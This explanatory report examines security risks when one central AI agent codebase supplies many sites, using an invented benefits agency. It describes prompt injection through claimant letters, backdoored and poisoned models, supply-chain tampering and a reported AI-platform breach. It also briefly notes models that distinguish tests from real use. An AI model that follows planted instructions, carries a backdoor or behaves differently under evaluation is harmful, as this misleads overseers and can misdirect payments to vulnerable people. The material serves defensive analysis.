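# Security risks of running copies of one AI system at many sites from a central codebase

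## How one AI system is run at many sites

An organisation that wants an AI system in many places usually keeps one central copy and supplies every place from it, rather than building a separate system for each. A hospital group can do this for its hospitals, a bank for its branches, and a software company for thousands of unrelated customers. The central copy, called the master version, consists of the program code, the AI model, its standing instructions and its settings. A site is an office, hospital, plant or customer that uses the system with its own data and permissions. Each running copy is an instance, and all the instances that come from one master version make up a fleet.

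Companies have distributed office software and phone apps in much the same way for decades. AI complicates this because the most valuable part of the product is a file of numbers that nobody can understand by reading it, and because the product increasingly acts on the information it receives without a person's prior approval.

The example throughout is an invented benefits agency with 400 offices. In each office, an AI system reads claimants' letters, looks up their case files and drafts payments, which a caseworker then releases. Head office keeps the master version of the system and supplies copies to every office.

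The benefits agency's system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, sending messages or running code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a language model with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A benefits agency that gives an agent access to payments already goes against that advice. The six agencies report that agents are also increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

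### What the master version contains

The most expensive component is the model, which consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, singles out weights for protection because they embody computing power, training data and research. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights benefits from all three without paying for them.

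An engineer can open an ordinary program and find the line that approves a payment, but cannot read a model's weights this way. This makes it easier to hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a well-known demonstration in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a yellow square on it. At the agency, a model with a backdoor might handle every letter properly except those containing a particular phrase.

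Ordinary code around the model passes text to it and carries out the actions it requests. That code depends on libraries, which are packages of software that other people write and maintain. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The attacker uploaded a package to a public index under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, "torchtriton". The standard installation program preferred the public index, so users who installed the software in the usual way got the attacker's package. It collected usernames, system files and the contents of home directories and sent them out.

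The master version also holds the system prompt and the settings that determine which tools the agent may use. The system prompt is a set of standing text instructions that the model receives before any user's request. In the agency, it might specify when the agent should ask a claimant for more evidence.

*Define your agent*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a commercial example. A customer writes one configuration that bundles the model, the system prompt, the tools, connections to outside services and files of specialist instructions. Every later session refers to that configuration by an identifier. A change produces a new numbered version, and the customer can list the old ones. Anthropic also supplies ready-made tools for writing code, reading files and searching the web, and their permission policy is "always_allow" unless the customer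 sets another. If head office leaves a default like this unchanged, it can reach 400 offices without anybody having chosen it.

### From the master version to a working office

Where sites hold their own copies, they receive changes to the master version through the update channel. Staff at the centre build, sign and publish the new version, and each site then fetches, verifies and installs it. The digital signature is a value that the centre computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the keyholder signed exactly this file. A valid signature is evidence of where the file came from, but it doesn't show that the file is safe or works correctly.

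A running instance handles a letter roughly as follows. The office scans the letter, and the code gives the model the system prompt and then the letter's text. The model outputs a request to open the claimant's case file, and the code opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then drafts a payment, which the code enters in the payments system for a caseworker to check.

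All of this reaches the model as text, and a model cannot reliably distinguish the agency's instructions from a stranger's words in a letter. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting text in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A claimant's letter could contain an instruction to replace the bank account number on somebody's record, and if the letter arrives as a file, the instruction could be hidden in white type on a white background.

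The data, permissions and memory differ from one office to the next. An office in one district should hold and open only its own claimants' files. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes agents that combine short-term and long-term memory with searches of an organisation's own records. Two instances with identical weights can therefore give different answers because they draw on different material. If memory sits outside the master version, as it would for these offices, a new release does not clean it, and planted text that has entered one office's memory can outlast several updates.

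Permissions depend on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to another system. In some products, the instances do not have their own credentials. Microsoft, for example, offers a template called a blueprint, from which an organisation can create many agents. Each agent has its own identity, but according to Microsoft the agents hold no credentials and rely on the blueprint to obtain access tokens. Permissions that an administrator grants to the blueprint pass to every agent made from it, and disabling the blueprint stops all of them from signing in. This makes a large number of agents easier to manage, but it also means that a thief who obtains the blueprint's credentials could get access tokens for all of them.

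### Three forms of supply

In the first form, the model runs only at the centre and every site calls it over the network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and most of them presumably use a hosted service. If the agency chose this form, the text of every letter and case file that the agent handled would leave the office. A failure at the centre would stop all 400 offices at once. A change to the model would take effect at the next request, and no office could refuse it. The advantage is that the weights stay at the centre, where a specialist team can guard them.

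Hosting can also be more or less centralized. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, a customer can run an agent session in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's own infrastructure in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code.

In the second form, each site runs a local copy and stays connected to the centre over a network link that carries updates, commands, logs and login credentials. Google sells its Gemini models this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware and keeps all its data on its premises, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software.

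Google Cloud requires even local installations to keep a constant internet connection so that it can confirm that each machine is still running approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until it returns, leaving an agency office without its agent. According to Google Cloud's *How Distributed Cloud connected works*, other workloads on the underlying platform can run for up to seven days without a connection, after which the installation has to refresh its login tokens and storage encryption keys.

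The main security risk in this form of deployment is the live connection that Google's engineers use to install updates and security patches on machines inside the customer's building. An intruder who gained the engineers' access could try to install malicious software. The model's weights are also exposed, because they are stored on hardware at every site instead of in one data centre.

Hardware costs affect how the system is deployed, and therefore its security. One Gemini installation of this kind takes one certified server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. A server in every office would mean 400 servers and 3,200 processors, so the agency would more likely share a few servers between regions or run a smaller model. To fit a model on modest hardware, engineers often reduce the precision of its weights, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this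 conversion triggered malicious behaviour. Head office could test the full model, find nothing wrong, and send the offices a compressed version that behaves differently.

The third form has no live connection. A disconnected site receives an update only when somebody brings it in and local staff approve it. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini generally available in this form for customers with strict rules on where their data may go. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff download the software on a connected machine, carry it across on an external drive or thumb drive, and compare a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to make sure that nothing changed on the way.

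An attacker at the centre cannot send commands to an office supplied this way, but the drive still carries the same master version, including any flaw or backdoor in it, and a matching checksum will not reveal either. Fixes also arrive late. Google Cloud leaves updates and system monitoring to the customer for its portable disconnected appliance. With 400 offices, that means 400 local decisions about when to install updates, some of them delayed because staff are away. Head office would not see the logs unless someone carried them back.

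### What the agency has to protect

Security specialists divide the aims of their work into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the NSA and its partners apply the same three to AI systems.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the agency's information. Case files contain medical details, addresses and bank account details, and some claimants are hiding from violent partners. The system prompt also needs protection if it contains the agency's rules for identifying suspicious claims.

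Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system. A payment should go to the right person in the right amount, and the instance that drafted it should be running the model and instructions that head office approved. Failures can go unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work. The agency's set-up is close to the one in this scenario. The caseworker who releases each payment is an obstacle to an attacker only if they read the drafts with some care, which gets harder after several hundred correct ones.

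Availability means that the system works when people need it. A four-day outage of a payment system seriously harms a claimant with no savings, even if no record leaks and no figure changes. The aims can conflict. An office that suspects an intruder on its live connection can protect its files by disconnecting, but in the Gemini arrangement it then has half an hour of service left.

### Why organisations choose central supply

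The strongest security argument for running every office's agent from one master version is that problems can be fixed quickly. Suppose a caseworker discovers a wording that makes the agent send money to the wrong account. Head office corrects the problem once, and the correction goes to every office. If the offices had 400 separately maintained systems, somebody would have to repair each one, and a few would very likely still be unrepaired a year later.

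Cost is probably the main reason organisations use a centrally run system in practice. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that for most organisations the code around a model is overhead. The code needs adjusting for each model, and Anthropic found that a workaround it had built for one model was useless on the next. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a service that does this work, but few benefits offices employ anyone who could do it themselves. Dwarkesh's *What fully automated firms will look like* makes a related point about a future of human-level AI, where a firm can spread the cost of training one system over thousands of copies and so can afford to train it far more deeply. Dwarkesh puts only 25% confidence in his overall picture, but present systems also allow costs to be shared across copies.

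Equal treatment is a further reason for a public body to run the same system at every site. Two claimants in the same circumstances should get the same decision in different towns. A common model with common instructions makes that more likely, though differences in local data and memory can still lead to different decisions.

Running the system centrally also makes oversight easier. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs, keep code and models under version control, and be ready to return quickly to the last working version. A head office with a security team can do this for the whole fleet, including local offices with twelve staff that could not do it themselves. None of these sources measures how much safer a centrally supplied fleet is than the same number of independent systems. It is very likely safer against everyday faults, but a failure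 at the centre can affect all 400 offices at once.

### The routes of attack

An attacker, or in some cases an accident, can do harm through this arrangement in six ways:

- A shared flaw, a weakness present in every instance because all come from the same master version, lets a letter that fools one office fool the other 399.
- An intruder at the centre alters the master version itself, whether in the code, a library, the weights or the system prompt.
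- A malicious or faulty update travels down the update channel to the sites.
- A break-in at one office exposes that office's files and any credentials within reach of its instance.
- Planted text spreads from one instance to another through messages, shared files or shared memory.
- Whoever controls the centre, the agency itself or its supplier, misuses the power to change, watch or switch off every copy.

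## Why identical copies fail together

A shared flaw can cluster break-ins in time without raising the average number of offices that an attacker breaks into each year. The agency gets none for a very long time and then all of them at once, instead of a few every year.

### Four hundred offices at 1% each

Suppose each of the hypothetical agency's 400 offices has a 1% chance of a breach in any given year. The expected number of breached offices is then 400 × 0.01 = 4 per year. This is true even if breaches at different offices are related, because expected values add whether or not events are independent.

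If each of the agency's 400 offices has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and the offices fail independently, the agency has at least one breach in about 98% of years (1 − 0.99^400). The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, is √(400 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2. Most years have between two and six breaches, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a hundred million.

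Now suppose every breach comes from a flaw that all the offices share. In 99 years out of 100 no office is breached, and in the remaining year all 400 are. The expected number of breaches per year is still 4, but the standard deviation is 400 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 40.

Simultaneous breaches matter mainly because the agency's losses grow faster than the number of breached offices. If four offices are breached, head office can send them its security team, and neighbouring offices can take over their claims for a week. If all 400 are down, no office can take over the claims, and everyone who lives on benefits goes unpaid.

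Most fleets presumably lie somewhere between the two extremes. Reliability engineers, who have the same problem with duplicate pumps and backup generators, often use the beta-factor model. It attributes a share β of each component's chance of failure to causes common to all the components, and the rest to causes that affect only that component. If each office has a 1% chance of a breach per year and β = 0.1, a common cause breaches all 400 offices once in a thousand years on average. The remaining 0.9% chance per office adds up to an average of 3.6 separate breaches in an ordinary year.

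| | Independent | β = 0.1 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches per year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Chance that all 400 fall | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 13 | 40 |

The common cause produces a tenth of the expected breaches but accounts for about 98% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the agency halved local break-ins, the standard deviation would stay at about 13. Halving β would reduce it to about 9.

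The same arithmetic applies to backups. Suppose a second agent checks every payment, and each agent gets 1% of payments wrong. Both agents will be wrong on one payment in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but on about eleven in 10,000 if β = 0.1.

The value of 0.1 was chosen for convenience, and none of the studies below measures β for a fleet of AI agents. The model is also crude, since it assumes that a common cause hits every site or none. It is still useful because it separates how often a site fails from how many sites fail together, and the dispute over uniform software is about that difference.

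### The old argument about monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that a computer attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as the emergency call system, or spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. A country can guard its few unique systems, but not millions of ordinary computers. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread through those computers so quickly because nearly all of them had the same weaknesses.

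The most useful part of their report is its distinction between redundancy and diversity. A spare generator protects a hospital against a random breakdown, but a spare computer with the same flaw as the first gives no protection against an attack that can reach both. To protect against such attacks, Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one kind of computer and operating system, as a farmer plants more than one crop. The passages on Microsoft's motives call for some caution because the report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly during the US antitrust case, but the point about redundancy does not depend on those passages.

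Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later listed flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on his blog Schneier on Security. He writes that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. The farming analogy also overstates the benefit of diversity, because potatoes in South America owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties, while a company that buys a second operating system has only two. And since a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, a second system can give an intruder another way in.

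The US Air Force faced this question when it planned to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. In October 2007, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University brought together 18 speakers to discuss the plan. Schneider (2008) reported the outcome in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. It rests on dividing attacks into three classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's setup, technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and trust attacks exploit one machine's trust in another.

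Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because experts can prepare a single set-up carefully, whereas someone is bound to get one of hundreds of different set-ups wrong. It makes technology attacks worse for the reasons Geer and colleagues gave. The workshop found that diversity could increase the danger of trust attacks, because one weak machine may let an intruder into the whole network.

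The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness at the time, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the uniform desktop and add artificial diversity. One such technique loads a program at a different memory location on each computer, so an attack that relies on knowing the location usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, made the case for this combination to a wider audience and called it "a very sensible defense".

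In the beta-factor model, uniform software lowers each office's chance of a breach but raises β. Suppose that offices looking after their own systems would each have a 3% chance of a breach per year, and that central supply cuts this to 1% with β = 0.1. The expected number of breaches per year falls from 12 to 4, but the agency takes on a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing every office. Birman and Schneider's argument is strongest where common mistakes cause most of the damage, and Geer and colleagues' is strongest where society could not cope with a rare total failure. Both conditions arguably apply to a national benefits system.

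Identical copies can also warn each other. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent instances of the same application monitor themselves for attacks and notify the rest when they detect one. One office's warning about a fraudulent letter is useful to all the others because they share the same weakness. This only works if the attacker starts with one office and somebody notices the attack.

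### What carries over to AI models

The point about configuration carries over almost unchanged to decisions such as which files an agent may open and which payments it may draft.

Technology attacks also carry over, and in a worse form. The agency's instances have the same weights and system prompt, so a letter that misleads one will tend to mislead the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes a table of what AI systems can share, which lists adversarial inputs that transfer between systems because of common model ancestry and prompt injection flaws that recur in every system with the same prompts and tools. An attacker doesn't need a worm to exploit this, because the offices' postal addresses are public and mailing 400 letters costs little.

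If the agency uses a model that anyone can download or rent, a fraudster can also test thousands of wordings in private and post only the one that works.

The same letter might not succeed in every office, because models usually have some randomness in their output and each office has different files and memory. It might succeed in 120 offices and fail in 280. That is less than the total failure the beta-factor model assumes, but 120 is still thirty times the number the agency expects in a year.

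Artificial diversity, which made uniform desktops acceptable to Birman and Schneider, has no obvious counterpart here. It changes low-level details of a program, such as its memory layout, while preserving what the program does. Prompt injection works through the meaning of the text instead, and an agent that couldn't understand letters would be useless to the agency. Schneider's workshop report noted that the technique did not handle interpreted languages, in which a program reads text and carries it out as instructions. A language model reading a letter is much closer to that case than to the programs that memory randomization protects.

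Central testing has a similar weakness. Head office tests the master version once for all 400 offices, which is efficient if the test is informative, but a misleading result is wrong for every office. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

A compromised AI supply chain can also create a common risk for organisations that are otherwise independent, according to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure by researchers at CSIRO, the Australian science agency. In the review, this chain includes training data, weights, cloud services and update channels. In one example, an electricity grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to help with incidents. An attacker tampers with a document source or model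 update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts the advice, which puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information.

This scenario is hypothetical, and Thapa and colleagues, whose synthesis is qualitative, do not estimate how likely such a chain of events is. Their practical point is still a good one. Engineers map which substations depend on which power lines, but a map of physical connections will not show that two utilities bought the same model.

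Ghanem makes a related criticism of the standard for independent software checking. The standard requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, but the two can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, with the same blind spots.

### The same models without a centre

Sites could try to avoid this problem by each choosing and running their own model, with no master version. Many computer owners have in effect tried this with Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

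*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries whose owners had done this, based on 293 days of scanning (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly half of the machines advertised that their models could use tools.

The total overstates the group's size at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the machines exactly once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted 10,600 exposed instances, of which 1,500 responded to a test question.

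These owners chose for themselves what to install, but they mostly installed the same things. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure SentinelLABS tried. One compressed file format appeared on 48% of the machines, probably because it lets capable models run on ordinary hardware. A flaw in how these compressed models process certain text could therefore affect many of the machines at once. SentinelLABS has not reported such a flaw, so the danger is hypothetical for now.

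SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could switch these machines off. For the same reason, if somebody finds a flaw in them, no central operator could send out a fix. For nearly a fifth of the machines, the researchers could not determine what kind of network they belonged to, let alone whom to contact.

Having no centre removes some risks, because there is no master version for an intruder to take over or use to send everyone a malicious update. But these owners have kept much of the uniformity that Geer and colleagues feared, and have given up the expert configuration and quick repairs that Birman and Schneider counted in its favour. A competent central team would have prevented set-up mistakes such as exposing a model to the internet without a password.

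### Do different models make different mistakes?

Head office could guard against shared failures by supplying one model to half of the offices and another to the rest, or by having several models check each payment. Both plans depend on different models making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. The 60% figure is sometimes quoted as if it covered the whole study, as in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*.

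Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that buys the two best models may therefore get less diversity than one that buys a good model and a mediocre one. Buying from different companies may also add less diversity than expected. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

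Some of the agreement between models comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, all but one did. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. The correlation among real mistakes is therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported figures, but flawed questions are unlikely to explain all of the correlation.

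Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is harmless, since competent recruiters should agree that some people don't fit the job. The rest matters to a benefits agency, because a second model may also reject a claimant whom the first wrongly rejected.

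### What voting achieves

Programming offers a stricter test because a computer can check whether each answer is right. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-launch program without communicating, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They set up 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed an initial screening.

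They then ran all 48 programs on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had errors in the same geometry calculation. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

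Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But these averages overstate the benefit, because one very bad program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and the others averaged only about 173. A majority vote easily overrules one bad program, but it doesn't help when two of the three share a mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

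*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems to compare the actual gain from voting among programs with the gain if their errors were independent. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent errors. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

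Nogueira and colleagues also found that varying the style of the prompt made hardly any difference, so the agency's 400 offices would probably still make much the same mistakes if each wrote its own instructions for one common model. The overlap between failures increased on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so the overlap may be greatest where it does the most harm. No mixture of models did better than the best single model, which reached 0.98, while the most reliable pair reached 0.97. The researchers did not test the largest models, and competition problems are tidier than benefit claims.

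Errors can coincide even between models that have nothing in common, simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Let b be the probability that one model drafts a wrong payment for a given letter, and t the probability that a second model misses the error. Ghanem, following earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, writes the share of letters that lead to an undetected error as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

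where E is the average over all letters. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the letters that confuse the first model also tend to confuse the second.

Suppose one letter in ten is hard. On hard letters, the drafting model errs 20% of the time and the checking model misses 60% of the errors. On easy letters, the figures are 1% and 10%. The averages across all letters are 2.9% and 15%, and multiplying them gives about 4 undetected errors per 1,000 letters. The actual number is about 13, because most errors occur on the hard letters, where the checker misses a larger share of them. Ghanem expects shared training data and model ancestry to increase the covariance between the models' failures further. The full claim is that AI systems that write, defend and test software fail together, which Ghanem presents as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

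### The price of a second model

The agency could run one model in half of its 400 offices and a different model in the other half. If each model had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, all 400 offices would fail together about once in a million years. If half of the flaws in either model also worked on the other, all the offices would fail together once in 2,000 years, only half as often as with a single model. The studies do not show which figure is closer, because they measured ordinary mistakes and not deliberate attacks. The 60% agreement on exam questions is not the probability that a malicious letter works on both models. The studies do suggest, however, that assuming independence would badly underestimate the risk.

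A limited improvement of this kind might still justify the cost, because losing 200 offices is much better than losing 400. But the agency would need a second master version, with its own tests, system prompt, supplier and update schedule. This would take less than twice the staff, since some of the expertise overlaps, but it would take time away from securing the first model. The agency would also lose some of the equal treatment that a common model provides. Having three models vote on every payment would keep decisions uniform, at roughly three times the computing cost.

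The easiest way to add independent checks is probably to use tools that don't rely on a language model. Ghanem argues that conventional, rule-based tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. At the agency, a few lines of ordinary code could hold any payment to a bank account that had changed within the past fortnight until somebody had phoned the claimant. The letter isn't an input to that code, so its wording can't affect whether the rule is applied. The check would not catch a wrong amount sent to the right account.

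A caseworker can also provide some independence, but Ghanem points out that people who see the machine's answer before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The caseworker should therefore read the letter before the agent's draft, although this gives up some of the time the agency bought the system to save.

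## Compromise of the master version

An attacker who can change the master version can add a flaw of their own and choose which letters trigger it, rather than having to exploit a flaw that head office introduced by mistake. Head office then sends the added flaw to all 400 offices.

The parts of the master version differ in who can reach them, how quickly a change takes effect and how easily anybody would notice it. At the agency, the comparison looks roughly like this:

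| Part | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | How somebody could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Head office developers and the outside authors of libraries | At the next release | A reviewer reads the changed lines |
| System prompt and settings | Anyone who can write to the place where head office stores them | Often at the next request, without a release | Someone compares the live text with the approved text |
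| Weights | The model's supplier, or anyone who can replace the file | When the offices load the new file | A checksum reveals that the file changed, but not what the change does |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developers collect, possibly including the public | After the next training run, perhaps months later | Someone finds the planted examples, or a test happens to include the trigger |

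### Source code

Source code is the easiest part to protect because people can read it. Version-control software records every change with its author and date, and a second developer can read the new lines before they go into the program. Code that copied every case file to an outside address would stand out in a short change.

Code review works less well on long changes, which people tend to skim, and on bugs that look like honest mistakes, such as a permission check that leaves out one type of user. An attacker may find it easier to publish a malicious version of a library, because nobody at a benefits agency reads all the libraries its system uses. But a change to the agency's own code has to wait for a release, which gives reviewers and testers some time to find it.

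### System prompt and settings

A system prompt is even easier to read than code, but many systems load it from a database while they are running. If the agency's system did this, anyone who could edit the database entry could change the agent's behaviour in every office that uses it, without a release or a developer looking at the change. They could remove an instruction to ask for evidence when a claimant's bank details change, and the removal could take effect from the next letter. Settings have the same weakness, and changing a single value might give the agent a tool it wasn't supposed to have.

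A security test in 2026 reportedly found prompts stored this way at the consulting firm McKinsey, whose staff use an internal assistant called Lilli. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, says in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that it aimed an AI agent at Lilli on 28 February without any login details. The agent found 22 entry points that required no login, one of which had a SQL injection flaw, a long-familiar type that lets an outsider's request run as a database command. According to CodeWall, the agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours.

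CodeWall reports that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database and that an attacker could have rewritten them with one command. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any. It told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed in a statement on 11 March that Lilli had a vulnerability and said that it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention system prompts, so CodeWall is the only source for the claim that outsiders could have rewritten them. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it sent, so outsiders cannot check all of its claims. The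 claim about system prompts is still plausible, because McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and SQL injection often lets attackers change data as well as read it.

An organisation can log every write to the database and regularly compare the live prompt with an approved copy, so CodeWall goes too far when it writes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". CodeWall is probably right that few organisations do this. The incident also shows that an attacker may not need to know anything about AI to take control of an AI system, since on CodeWall's account nobody had to trick the model.

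### Weights from outside suppliers

A benefits agency would almost certainly get its model from another organization. Anyone who tampers with the weights before head office downloads them can affect every decision the agent makes. The checksum will still match, because head office never had a clean copy to compare against.

Some common file formats for weights can also contain program code, which runs as soon as a computer loads the model. Scanning tools look for such code and publish warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how often developers use models despite the warnings. They searched open-source projects for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

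Of these models, 3,757 (22.1%) were named in at least one project. The names appeared in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 projects. Developers had also produced 419 further models by fine-tuning flagged ones, that is, training them further on a smaller set of examples. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had about 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which inherited its unsafe file format.

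Nguyen and colleagues then analysed the code around these references and found no recurring pattern that included a check of the model's origin. However, a flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and a name in public code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model for anything important. Private organisations may also be more careful than volunteers. Even so, a head office that picked one of the 419 descendants might have to trace the model's ancestry to learn that there had been a warning.

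### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also affect the weights without access to the file, by planting text that developers later use for training (data poisoning). Large models learn mostly from public web pages, so the attacker may only need to publish text online.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document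 began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

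The experiments do not show whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues also planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened with more training on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. Producing gibberish is also a more modest goal than a fraudster would have, such as making the agent draft a believable payment to the wrong account, and the study did not test a backdoor of that kind.

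Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is a fair point about companies that train models, but it helps the agency much less, since a customer who receives only the weights has no training data to inspect.

### How well can backdoors be detected?

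The agency would therefore have to look for backdoors in the finished model. The most extensive test of whether this is possible was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the organisers tried them on models the teams had not seen, some of which had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

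The teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender can compare them with other models known to be clean or backdoored. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly on larger models.

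In one round with large language models, the four best detectors ranked every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. But the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, though, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

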